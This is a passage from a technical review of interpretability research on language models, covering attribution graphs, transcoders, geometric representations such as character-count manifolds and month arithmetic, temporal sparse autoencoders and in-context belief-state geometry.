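Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For the 18-layer model, its top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy tokens. Errors build up from layer to layer, so to explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues construct a "local replacement model" for that prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at each layer and token. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head draws from each earlier token) and the factors that rescale the activations at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original exactly. *Latent Planning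 Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for that input, because the corrections are specific to it.

With these parts frozen, the input to each latent is a weighted sum of the values of earlier latents. The graph has an edge from a source latent s to a target latent t with the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's value, and w(s→t) is the amount that one unit of the source adds to the target's input. The method computes w by following the source's decoder vectors through the residual stream and the frozen heads to the target's encoder row. Suppose a target has two sources, with values 3 and 2 and connecting weights 0.5 and −0.25, so their edges are 1.5 and −0.5. If the error terms add another 0.2, the target's input is 1.2, and the target fires if its threshold is below that.

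The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the likely next tokens and the transcoder's errors. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backwards ends when it reaches one.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute sizes of the edges and scale them so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of one node on another over paths of every length is

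B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The researchers keep the nodes and edges that most influence the output. A completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from nodes still in the graph instead of from errors or deleted nodes. On one prompt that asks for an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87, and the default setting reduced it to 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. The researchers then group latents with similar roles by hand.

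### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. Both routes lead to latents that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut alongside the two-step route from Dallas through Texas to "Austin".

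The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the route in Haiku itself. When they pushed the Dallas latents to negative values, the Texas latents weakened, the capital-naming group hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming group led to answers that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

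The changes in other latents are weaker evidence than the changes in the answer, because these interventions hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, which makes direct effects before that layer agree with the graph by construction. That doesn't explain why the answer changes to "Sacramento". This change is good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate representation of the state, though it doesn't confirm every edge in the graph.

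### How often the graphs explain an answer

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs explain only a small part of what the model does. For example, the researchers found latents for a planned rhyme word in about half the rhyming couplets. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right latents, or the model may not have planned.

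Single edges are more reliable than long paths. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one latent on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first latent from the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change in the real model and the local replacement model. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but became less similar over the following layers. Their sizes diverged more than their directions, particularly with larger dictionaries.

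Some failures follow directly from the method. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the refusal to its source. The graphs also omit inactive latents, which can matter. For example, Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. Explaining a false answer may require knowing what suppressed those latents.

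Feature splitting makes it hard to generalise from one graph to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them. They found none, and the latents became more specific as the dictionary grew. Two prompts could therefore have graphs with different latents even if the model treats them the same way.

### Connections pooled over all prompts

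A transcoder also has connections that don't depend on the prompt. For the direct route through the residual stream, *Circuit Insights* (2025) separates an edge into an activation that varies with the input and a connection that doesn't. In a cross-layer transcoder, the fixed part is

V(s→t) = (sum of the decoder vectors that s adds before t reads) · (encoder row of t)

A table of these weights would in principle show how all the latents in the dictionary are connected, but interference obscures the meaningful connections. Millions of latents share one residual stream and their directions overlap, so nearly every pair has some connection. Two latents can have a large weight between them that has no effect because they never fire on the same text. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a latent that promotes the names of games, many had no clear link to games.

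They got a more readable list by taking joint firing into account:

V(s→t) × average of a(s)a(t) / average of a(t)

If two latents never fire together, the score is zero, however large V is. This removed many of the unrelated connections, but some pairs with a tiny V rose to the top because they fire together so often, so the ranking partly measures co-occurrence rather than connection strength. The score also misses inhibition. If one latent always switches another off, the two never fire together, so this very strong connection scores zero.

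Connections among features are easier to map when the inputs are limited. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues mapped the connections among 2,931 latents of the 18-layer model and could interpret most of them. The map is usable, but it covers only a narrow task for which they could list every input.

### Why a head attends where it does

Graphs built with frozen attention patterns also omit how the model computes those patterns. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the heads attended to that token.

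Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. Before normalisation, a head's score for drawing on token k from token q is x(q) · W x(k), where the matrix W belongs to the head. Writing each activation vector as a sum of latents times their decoder directions turns the score into a sum over pairs:

Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(q) fⱼ(k) (dᵢ · W dⱼ) + terms for offsets and errors

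In the "Sally" example, the largest terms showed that the relevant heads search both for any name and for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents on "Sally", but only in those heads' scores. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. In a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to whichever option activates "correct answer" latents.

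*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns pairs of features into rules, in which one feature followed later by another makes an output feature more or less likely.

The number of possible routes through attention heads between two latents grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. To keep track of the heads, Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and computed edges only between neighbouring layers. Unlike edges between transcoder latents, these edges pass through the MLPs' own neurons, so they are not linear and may hold only near the given prompt. Two alternatives that avoid long chains of heads left larger errors. The attention scores also don't fully explain the attention pattern, because each token's share of attention depends on the other tokens' scores, and a token may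 get a large share only because the others scored low.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

Gurnee and colleagues list the latents involved in predicting line breaks, then describe the same computation geometrically. In text wrapped to a fixed width, a model has to predict when a line will end, although its input doesn't include the lengths of the tokens. In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop. Haiku correctly predicts a line break.

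In the attribution graph, latents for the current position and for the width of the previous line activate latents for the distance to the limit. Together with latents for the planned word "aluminum", these activate a latent that predicts a line break.

Ten latents together cover the character count, each responding to a range of counts, and the ranges are wider at higher counts. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors at each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions contained 95 per cent of the variance. In those dimensions the averages lie along a twisting curve, which the ten latents reconstruct closely. When the researchers removed the six dimensions, Haiku's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count of 42 with another count within those dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

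The curve makes it easy to compare the count with the width. Suppose a count i has the coordinates (cos ωi, sin ωi) and a line width w has the coordinates (cos ωw, sin ωw). An attention head can rotate the count forward by the angle ωε before taking the inner product, which gives

cos(ω(w − i − ε))

This is highest when ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If each quantity were represented by a single number, the head could only multiply i by w, and the product would keep rising instead of peaking at the end of the line. The real curve isn't a perfect circle, but a combination of such waves explains at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

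Gurnee and colleagues found this rotation in the weights of several heads. One head responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but others in the same layer use different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes all the relevant distances. In later layers, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary fitted to average activations distinguished line breaks from other tokens in real text with an AUC of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

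The character count also comes from several attention heads. In the first layer, each of these heads attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent ones. In effect, it multiplies the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of five heads' outputs forms a curve that predicts the count with an R² of 0.93.

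This mechanism also made it possible to predict an error. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@" in code diffs, where it marks a different place to start counting. Inserting "@@" into the ordinary prompt drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction, which previously had a probability of 0.79. Of 180 two-character strings tested, most had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly code symbols. Strings that drew more attention away from the line break tended to lower the probability more.

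Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of the latent-based description a "complexity tax". That description needs separate families of latents for the count, the width and the remaining space, plus all the connections between them, while the geometric one needs a few curves, a rotation and a boundary. However, they found the curves only with the help of the latents. An earlier attempt with probes alone made little progress, partly because they didn't know that the model represents the line's width separately from the current count. Studying the curve also required knowing how to vary the count. For the steps that depend on meaning, such as choosing "aluminum", they relied on latents alone.

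The study also bears on two earlier disputes. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way, apart from some splitting by line width, so larger dictionaries did not keep using more latents for this manifold. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the division. A circle of weekdays has no such starting point, so its division could still vary. The curve is also hard to explain by word co-occurrence, because a character count isn't a word in the text. It supports Modell and colleagues' view that extra dimensions are useful for computation.

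T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found latents in open models with similar hill-shaped responses to position. Automatic labels often missed the latents' role in counting, which makes such mechanisms harder to find by searching a catalogue. Model size alone did not determine how well a model predicted line breaks.

### Adding months in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds six months to August by computing 8 + 6 = 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving six steps round the circle of months.

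They first looked for where the model combines the month with the number. At each layer, they trained a small subspace so that copying its contents from one prompt to another changed the answer in the predicted way. On the last token, the month and the number were still separate just before the MLP in layer 18, and the answer was available just after it. Probes did not reliably find the circle of months on the last token until layers 22 to 25, although it was present all along on the token that names the starting month.

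Feucht and colleagues copied activations between tasks to find out what Llama had computed at layer 18. When they copied the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". When they copied it from a question about six months after August into an addition prompt, Llama answered 14, or sometimes 114. This worked in more than 60 per cent of cases, and the model never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 stayed distinct, although both correspond to March. Even when Llama got the month question wrong, as with twenty months after October, the copied activation produced the correct sum 63 per cent of the time.

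Llama does use circles for the addition, but they have different periods. It represents a sum n by the angles 2πn/T, mainly for T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, 14 has the same position as 4, and on the circle with period 2 it has the same position as every other even number. The larger periods help to distinguish numbers that share a position on the smaller circles. Switching off just 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the MLP in layer 18, reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in that MLP reduced it only to 86 per cent.

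This is compatible with the experiments in which Engels and colleagues moved a weekday round its circle, because later layers can read the starting day from the circle and then add in base 10. A circle alone therefore doesn't show which operation the model performs. In the line-break study, the evidence for a rotation comes from the heads' weights as well as the shape of the curve. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only forward addition, and they did not work out how the model turns 14 into February. The circle of months could still play a part in that step.

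The graph that Ameisen and colleagues made for 36 + 59 in Haiku shows latents performing similar arithmetic. One route adds the final digits, another estimates the size of the sum, and the two combine to give 95. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98.

The graph also contains latents for pairs of digits, such as a 6 and a 9. The model needs an intermediate step like this because a latent's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If g(a, b) is that input, then

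g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4)

A latent that fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect a sum of 5 directly. Ameisen and colleagues describe their latents as roughly high- and low-precision versions of the calculation with circles. Some latents, such as those for numbers beginning with 95, don't fit any period, so the circles don't fully replace the latents here.

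### What removing a latent does to the output

An attribution graph shows a latent's effects on one prompt. A catalogue could list those effects only if they were similar on other prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether they are, using three sparse autoencoder designs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

Removing a latent with value f and decoder direction d changes the reconstruction by −f d, so the direction of the change is always the same. Later layers then transform this change in ways that depend on the prompt. Hoang and colleagues recorded the resulting changes in the scores of all possible next tokens, using up to 64 contexts per latent. They checked whether each latent's changes pointed in one direction, both ways along one line or in several distinct directions, or lay within a small subspace.

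The comparison covers latents from several in-context tasks and one factual task. The in-context tasks, such as copying a random word, applying a made-up rule or following a translation format, depend on information in the prompt. The latents chosen for these tasks were active on at least 90 per cent of the examples. The latents chosen for the factual task help to control which country the model assigns to a city. The table leaves out factual latents with too few measurable effects and counts an in-context latent once for each task for which it was selected.

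| Shape of the effects | In-context, all designs | Factual, sparsity penalty | Factual, fixed k | Factual, nested dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No definable shape | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Mostly within a few dimensions | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| One direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Other | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Total | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

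On one task, removing a set of nine in-context latents reduced accuracy from 100 to 18 per cent, while removing sets of similarly active latents left it at 94 per cent. However, only three of the 239 in-context latents had effects in a consistent direction.

This is less surprising given how Hoang and colleagues selected the latents. A latent that is active whichever word the model must copy can't raise the score of the same word every time. Removing it might still consistently lower the correct word's score, so a measure based on that score could reveal a regular effect. "No definable shape" also means only that the effects failed every test at the chosen thresholds.

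The factual latents are a more serious problem for catalogues, because one might well expect a latent for a country to have a stable effect. Between 14 and 36 per cent of them had effects mostly within a few dimensions, but at most 1.2 per cent had effects in a single direction. This may be another reason why steering with one latent works unevenly, even if its label is accurate. All the results come from one layer of one small model.

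### A separate space for combinations

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) proposes that activation vectors also contain information about how features combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". On this view, some of the feature overlap that researchers treat as interference encodes these relationships.

Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA 3B, together with a second component that uses the latents to correct the reconstruction. One part of the correction is a weighted sum of the latents, and the other depends on products of pairs, fᵢfⱼ. Training the autoencoder and the second component together reduced the reconstruction error by 41 per cent and roughly halved the distortion of the model's predictions, compared with an ordinary autoencoder.

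Nearly all of the improvement came from the weighted sum, which is weak evidence for a separate space. If the correction adds a vector uᵢ for each unit of latent i, the reconstruction becomes

c + Σ fᵢdᵢ + Σ fᵢuᵢ = c + Σ fᵢ(dᵢ + uᵢ)

The weighted sum alone reduced the distortion of predictions by 50.9 per cent, and including the products raised this to 51.9 per cent. The products, the only part that goes beyond adding features, therefore contributed little. The weighted sum is an ordinary decoder with different directions, so its success suggests that the original decoder fitted the data badly, or that the correction could use latents that the decoder could not. Claflin trained on only 5 million tokens, and Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries for another model were still far from settled after that much training.

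The behavioural evidence is also weak. Claflin trained another autoencoder on the part of the correction that handles products, and chose one of its 7,500 latents because it responded strongly to combinations of formality and emotion. Changing that latent affected the scores of formal and emotional words in a way that the separate effects of formality and emotion did not explain (p = 0.027). Changing a latent without this sensitivity had no such effect. However, a single positive case can't show that models have a general code for combinations.

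The latents that disappeared when Bolik and colleagues added adjectives suggest that features may still combine in ways a sum can't express. A better test of Claflin's proposal would refit the decoder of an ordinary autoencoder of equal size, then measure how much the products improve reconstruction on new text. Even a clear improvement would only show what the activations at one layer contain. Finding out how the model combines "surprise" with "birthday" would still require tracing the computation through its attention heads and neurons.

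## How representations change from token to token as a model writes

Attention heads bring information from earlier words into the current token's activation vector, such as whether "surprise" goes with "birthday" or "diagnosis". An ordinary sparse autoencoder encodes each vector separately. Its latents can still respond to context, because the vector contains context, but training does not relate the latents on one token to those on the next. Anyone who uses a fixed catalogue also assumes that a direction keeps its meaning throughout a text and across prompts.

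### What earlier tokens explain

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, restate the training objective in terms of probability. Minimising the loss amounts to finding the most probable latents, given the activations, under a prior that describes which latent values are likely in advance. If zₜ is the list of latent values at token t and R is the sparsity penalty, the prior is

P(z₁, z₂, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × exp(−λR(z₂)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

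This is a product of separate factors, so it treats the latents at different tokens as independent. It also assumes that the number of active latents follows the same distribution throughout a text.

Activations from a Gemma and a Llama model fit neither assumption. Their intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent quantities describe them, rose steadily with position in the text. The previous 500 activation vectors together explained up to 80 per cent of the variance of the current one. Part of this is due to the number of vectors, since 500 random directions would capture about 22 per cent of a typical vector in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B.

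Despite the independence assumption, a latent for legal language can still fire on fifty tokens in a row if that helps reconstruction, although training gives no extra reward for it. The limit on active latents probably does more harm than this assumption. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations near some point vary in k or more independent ways, an accurate autoencoder with k active latents must use different sets of latents for neighbouring points. This is another cause of tiling, and it should get worse later in a text, when the dimension has grown but k has not.

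Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation vector into two parts that share one dictionary D:

xₜ = D pₜ + D nₜ

The predictable code pₜ is a weighted average of codes for earlier tokens, with weights from a trained attention layer. The new code nₜ is an ordinary sparse encoding of the remainder, xₜ − D pₜ. The sparsity limit applies only to nₜ. The current activation xₜ helps determine the attention weights, so pₜ is not predicted from earlier tokens alone.

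After training on a billion tokens from Gemma 2 2B, the method explained 79 per cent of the variance on web text, the same as the best standard autoencoder. It used a dense code as well as a sparse one, so matching that score does not show that it is better. The predictable part supplied about 80 per cent of the reconstruction's length but explained only 17 per cent of the variance, while the new part explained 66 per cent. A large component that hardly changes would add length but explain little variance, so some of the predictable part may be an offset common to most text.

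The method separated slowly changing information from quickly changing information. Lubana and colleagues divided the activations into slow and fast halves and scored the similarity of each half to the codes from 0 to 1. The predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half. The new code scored 0.19 and 0.75, and standard autoencoders scored about 0.36 and 0.54. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable codes were also much more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events.

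Another test used sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Clustering the predictable codes grouped the words correctly, whereas clustering standard latents grouped them according to the misleading reading. The numerical version of this test is less convincing. It requires the subject and verb to be about as similar in the ambiguous sentence as in "The sailors man the boat", and an average over earlier tokens might meet that requirement because it changes slowly.

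The new codes behave much like ordinary latents, and a catalogue can label them in the usual way. The predictable codes are harder to list because many latents are active at once and their meaning depends on how the whole code changes. The split worked best in the models' middle layers. At layer 26 of Llama, the new part dominated, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that standard autoencoders may be adequate for late layers.

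### Training latents to persist

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, make a smaller change. Their encoder still reads one token at a time, but the loss compares neighbouring tokens. They reserve a fifth of the 16,000 latents for high-level information and require these to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone. The other latents then reconstruct what remains. If zₜ now stands for the high-level latents only, the additional loss for a token is

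−log [exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁) / Σⱼ exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾)]

Here s is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the preceding tokens of all the texts in the training batch, including the token's own text. A second term does the same in the other direction. With two texts, a similarity of 0.9 to the token's own text and 0.1 to the other gives a loss of 0.37. If the high-level latents were the same everywhere, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would be 0.69. The latents therefore have to persist within a text and differ between texts to keep the loss low.

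On Gemma 2 2B, the temporal autoencoder explained 75 per cent of the variance, against 75 and 76 per cent for two standard designs, and its labels scored the same as theirs. Bhalla and colleagues measured smoothness by the largest change in a latent from one token to the next, relative to the change in the activation. The high-level latents scored 0.10 and the others 0.15, where lower is smoother. The whole dictionary scored 0.13, against 0.14 and 0.13 for the standard designs, so the new loss seems mainly to have separated slow latents from fast ones.

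When Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts, the most active latents switched at the boundaries, though some kept firing into the next text. Probes on the temporal latents were better at identifying the subject of an exam question and the particular question a token came from, with little or no loss on parts of speech. The loss trains almost directly for recognising the particular question, so the result on subjects is more informative. Contrasting each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour improved recognition of the question by 11 percentage points on Pythia 160M but worsened recognition of parts of speech by 10.

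The temporal latents also did better at steering in a test with 30 concepts, where a Llama model graded whether the output contained the concept and whether it was coherent. The labels differed between dictionaries, and one of the other dictionaries had narrower labels, which makes its success rate look worse. Feature absorption was at least as common as in the closest standard design. Of the two temporal methods, this one fits more easily into a catalogue because every latent keeps a fixed direction, and the catalogue can also record whether each latent belongs to the slow group.

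### Words on a grid

Both methods learn a dictionary once and apply it to every text. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested whether a prompt alone can change how a model arranges concepts. They placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk on it, such as "apple bird milk sand", where each word is next to the previous one on the grid. For each word, they averaged the activation vectors from its recent occurrences. As the walk grew longer, a plot of these averages on their first two principal components came to match the grid.

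To measure this without relying on a plot, they added up the squared distances between grid neighbours:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. This quantity, the Dirichlet energy, reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting valid next words. Park, Lee and colleagues concluded that the model first infers the structure and then uses it to make predictions.

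Another experiment used the weekdays, arranged on a ring in a shuffled order. The calendar circle stayed in the first two principal components of the model's representations, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order. A catalogue that describes only the calendar circle would still be correct on this prompt, but it would omit the order that the predictions follow.

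Arditi (2026) gives a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Induction circuits are pairs of attention heads that repeat earlier sequences. A previous-token head copies information about each word into the position after it, and an induction head uses this to find what followed the current word last time. In a random walk, whatever followed last time is always a valid next step. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut it to 0.30. Switching off 32 random heads left accuracy near 0.85.

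The grid survived the loss of the induction heads but not that of the previous-token heads. Arditi's explanation is that these heads add part of the preceding word's vector to the current one. Averaged over many occurrences, each word then contains a mixture of its neighbours. A ring of five or more words shows why this is enough. Give the words perpendicular vectors of length 1 and add to each the average of its two neighbours:

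vᵢ = eᵢ + ½eᵢ₋₁ + ½eᵢ₊₁

The inner product of two mixed vectors is 1 for neighbours, 0.25 for words two steps apart and, on a long enough ring, zero beyond that. Similarity therefore depends only on the distance round the ring, the same condition that produced circles from word co-occurrence. Arditi did the same for the grid using random vectors, and the grid appeared after one round of mixing.

If this account is right, the prompt may not create any new directions. The vector for "apple" after "bird" contains information about both words, and the grid appears only when a researcher averages over many tokens. A fixed catalogue with latents for the current and previous words could describe every token correctly without containing a grid. However, previous-token heads work from the start of a text, so the account does not explain why the grid takes so long to appear. Arditi also simplifies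 how the heads work, since they transform the vector they copy.

The same mixing complicates a test by Lubana and colleagues, who found the graph clearly in their predictable codes but only partly in standard latents. Those codes are averages over earlier tokens, and the most recent tokens in a random walk are near neighbours on the graph, so the method itself could sharpen the structure. For four of nine words, replacing the last token's predictable code with another word's shifted the model's predictions as the graph implies. This did not work with any other type of code.

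### Whether the model uses the arrangement

In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring, using the same 16 words for both. When the proportions were equal, they found both shapes in perpendicular subspaces, and they argue that copying local steps would have produced a single blend. Their numerical evidence is less clear, because the normalised energy for the ring rose from 0.785 to about 0.83 as the context grew, and a higher value means a worse match.

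Kowalyshyn and colleagues also took the last activation vector from a grid prompt and inserted it into a ring prompt that ended on the same word. In late layers, this transferred almost all of the preference for grid neighbours, including neighbours that had never appeared side by side in the ring prompt. Copying could still explain the transfer, because the grid prompt could have contained those pairs. A steering vector computed from separate prompts recovered about 45 per cent of the difference between the graphs, while random vectors had almost no effect. The steering vector worked much less well for the unseen pairs. The researchers conclude that copying and a representation of the graph operate together.

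A better test is one that a model cannot pass by copying. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) followed the walk with examples of a rule such as "two steps down" and asked the models to apply it to a new word. The Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models reached only about 40 per cent on the four-by-four grid. Some of them exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The activations for the same words also matched the grid less well in the examples of the rule than during the walk. Lepori and colleagues call the learned geometry largely "inert", meaning that a researcher can read it but the model does not use it for the new task.

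The models can use their map of the grid when the prompt includes demonstrations. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question, each with its own assignment of words to the grid. Accuracy rose in all three Qwen3 models they studied most closely. The demonstrations changed where the map lay in the activations, but didn't make the grid easier to read from them. A probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them, although the final walk was identical and the words kept much the same positions relative to one another.

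Matsutani and colleagues then removed the directions that encoded the grid. They retrained the probe and repeated the removal 20 times, because a single round could leave usable grid information in other directions. When the prompt contained demonstrations, this damaged predictions more than removing random directions did. The effect was partial, and they note that demonstrations also help in other ways, for example by helping the model rule out some candidate words.

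This result is harder to reconcile with a fixed catalogue than the grid itself is, because the same information about the same words lies along different directions depending on what comes earlier in the prompt. A latent that tracks position on the grid in one context could stop activating in another, and an auditor relying on it would wrongly conclude that the model no longer had the information.

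*Context Is King* (2026) reports a related effect with explicit rules in Gemma and Qwen models. When a rule conflicted with the calendar, the representations of the days shifted towards the new order. Stated relations could also arrange concepts in a cycle or a tree. The larger models used these arrangements most clearly. The measurements cover at most twelve concepts and were taken at one late layer, on the token just before the answer. They may reflect how a model prepares an answer more than how it represents Monday wherever the word occurs. That would explain why the old calendar circle persisted more in the experiment by Park, Lee and colleagues.

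### Probabilities of a hidden state

Activations can also move at every token while the directions stay fixed. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied hidden Markov models, artificial processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. Someone who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each state. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on the tokens would represent this list of probabilities, called the belief state.

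Let η be the current belief state, written as a row. For each token x, the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability that the process emits x and moves from state i (the row) to state j (the column). After x, the new belief state is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

Suppose a process writes the letters a and b. It writes a with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2, and after each letter it switches state with probability 0.1. The matrix for a has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18), and the matrix for b has the rows (0.18, 0.02) and (0.08, 0.72). If the belief state is (0.5, 0.5) and the process writes a, multiplying the belief state by the matrix for a gives (0.37, 0.13). These entries add up to 0.5, and dividing them by that sum gives the new belief state, (0.74, 0.26).

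| Letters so far | Probability of state 1 | Probability that the next letter is a |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| a | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| aa | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| aab | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| b | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The last two rows end in the same letter but have different belief states because the belief state also depends on the earlier letters. Even a long run of a's raises the probability of state 1 only to about 0.87, since the process may have just switched states.

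Belief states lie on a line segment when there are two states, and in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state when there are three. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3, a three-state process whose belief states form a fractal in that triangle. A linear map from the 64 numbers of the final residual stream recovered the fractal. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent everything to the centre, so the regression had not imposed the shape.

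In the two-state example, each belief state has its own next-letter probability, so a model that represented only these probabilities would look the same as one that represented belief states. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states share a next-token prediction. The distances between the model's representations of these states matched the distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token predictions. The full geometry appeared only when they combined the activations of all layers, so an autoencoder at the last layer would miss part of it.

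Fixed directions can describe such a representation, but the usual reading of a latent's value would be wrong. A half-active latent for state 1 would mean that the evidence is divided, not that state 1 is weakly present. A sparse autoencoder might also cover the triangle with latents for particular mixtures, and each latent could get a plausible label from the texts that produce its mixture.

There is still little evidence from more natural text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a student model on text from a teacher model that researchers had steered through eight hidden states arranged in a ring. A linear map could recover the belief state from the student, but its R² was only about 0.08 higher than for a control model that had seen the eight states just as often. The paper attributes this difference to the student learning how one state leads to the next.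 Most of what the map recovered was probably the current state, which a model can recognise from recent words without updating a belief as the formula describes.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looked for such shapes in Gemma 2 9B, where none had been planted. Levinson grouped the latents of a sparse autoencoder, fitted triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts to the groups, and found 13 candidates. Because tiling can produce the same shape, he tested whether position within the shape predicted more than any single latent did. Position had a highly significant advantage near the corners of three candidates and in the interior of four, where an activation would represent real uncertainty. Levinson calls this preliminary evidence. Nobody knows what the hidden states would be.

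## Dictionaries with groups, trees or blocks built in

An ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't indicate which latents belong together, so Levinson had to group them after training. Several newer designs build groups, levels or trees into the dictionary before training. This removes the need to group latents afterwards, but the trained dictionary will have that structure even if the model's features are not organised that way.

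### What each encoder can pick out

Ordinary sparse autoencoders have built-in limits too. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) derived these limits from the region of activation space in which a latent fires. A latent with a ReLU or a threshold fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can single out a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. Suppose three concepts form clusters at −3, 1 and 3 along a line. Wherever the boundary falls, the side containing the middle cluster also contains at least one of the others, so no such latent can respond to the middle concept alone. An encoder that keeps only the k largest readings is more flexible because its latents compete, and it can separate concepts that lie at different angles. But it uses the same number of latents for every input, regardless of how many dimensions the concept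 has.

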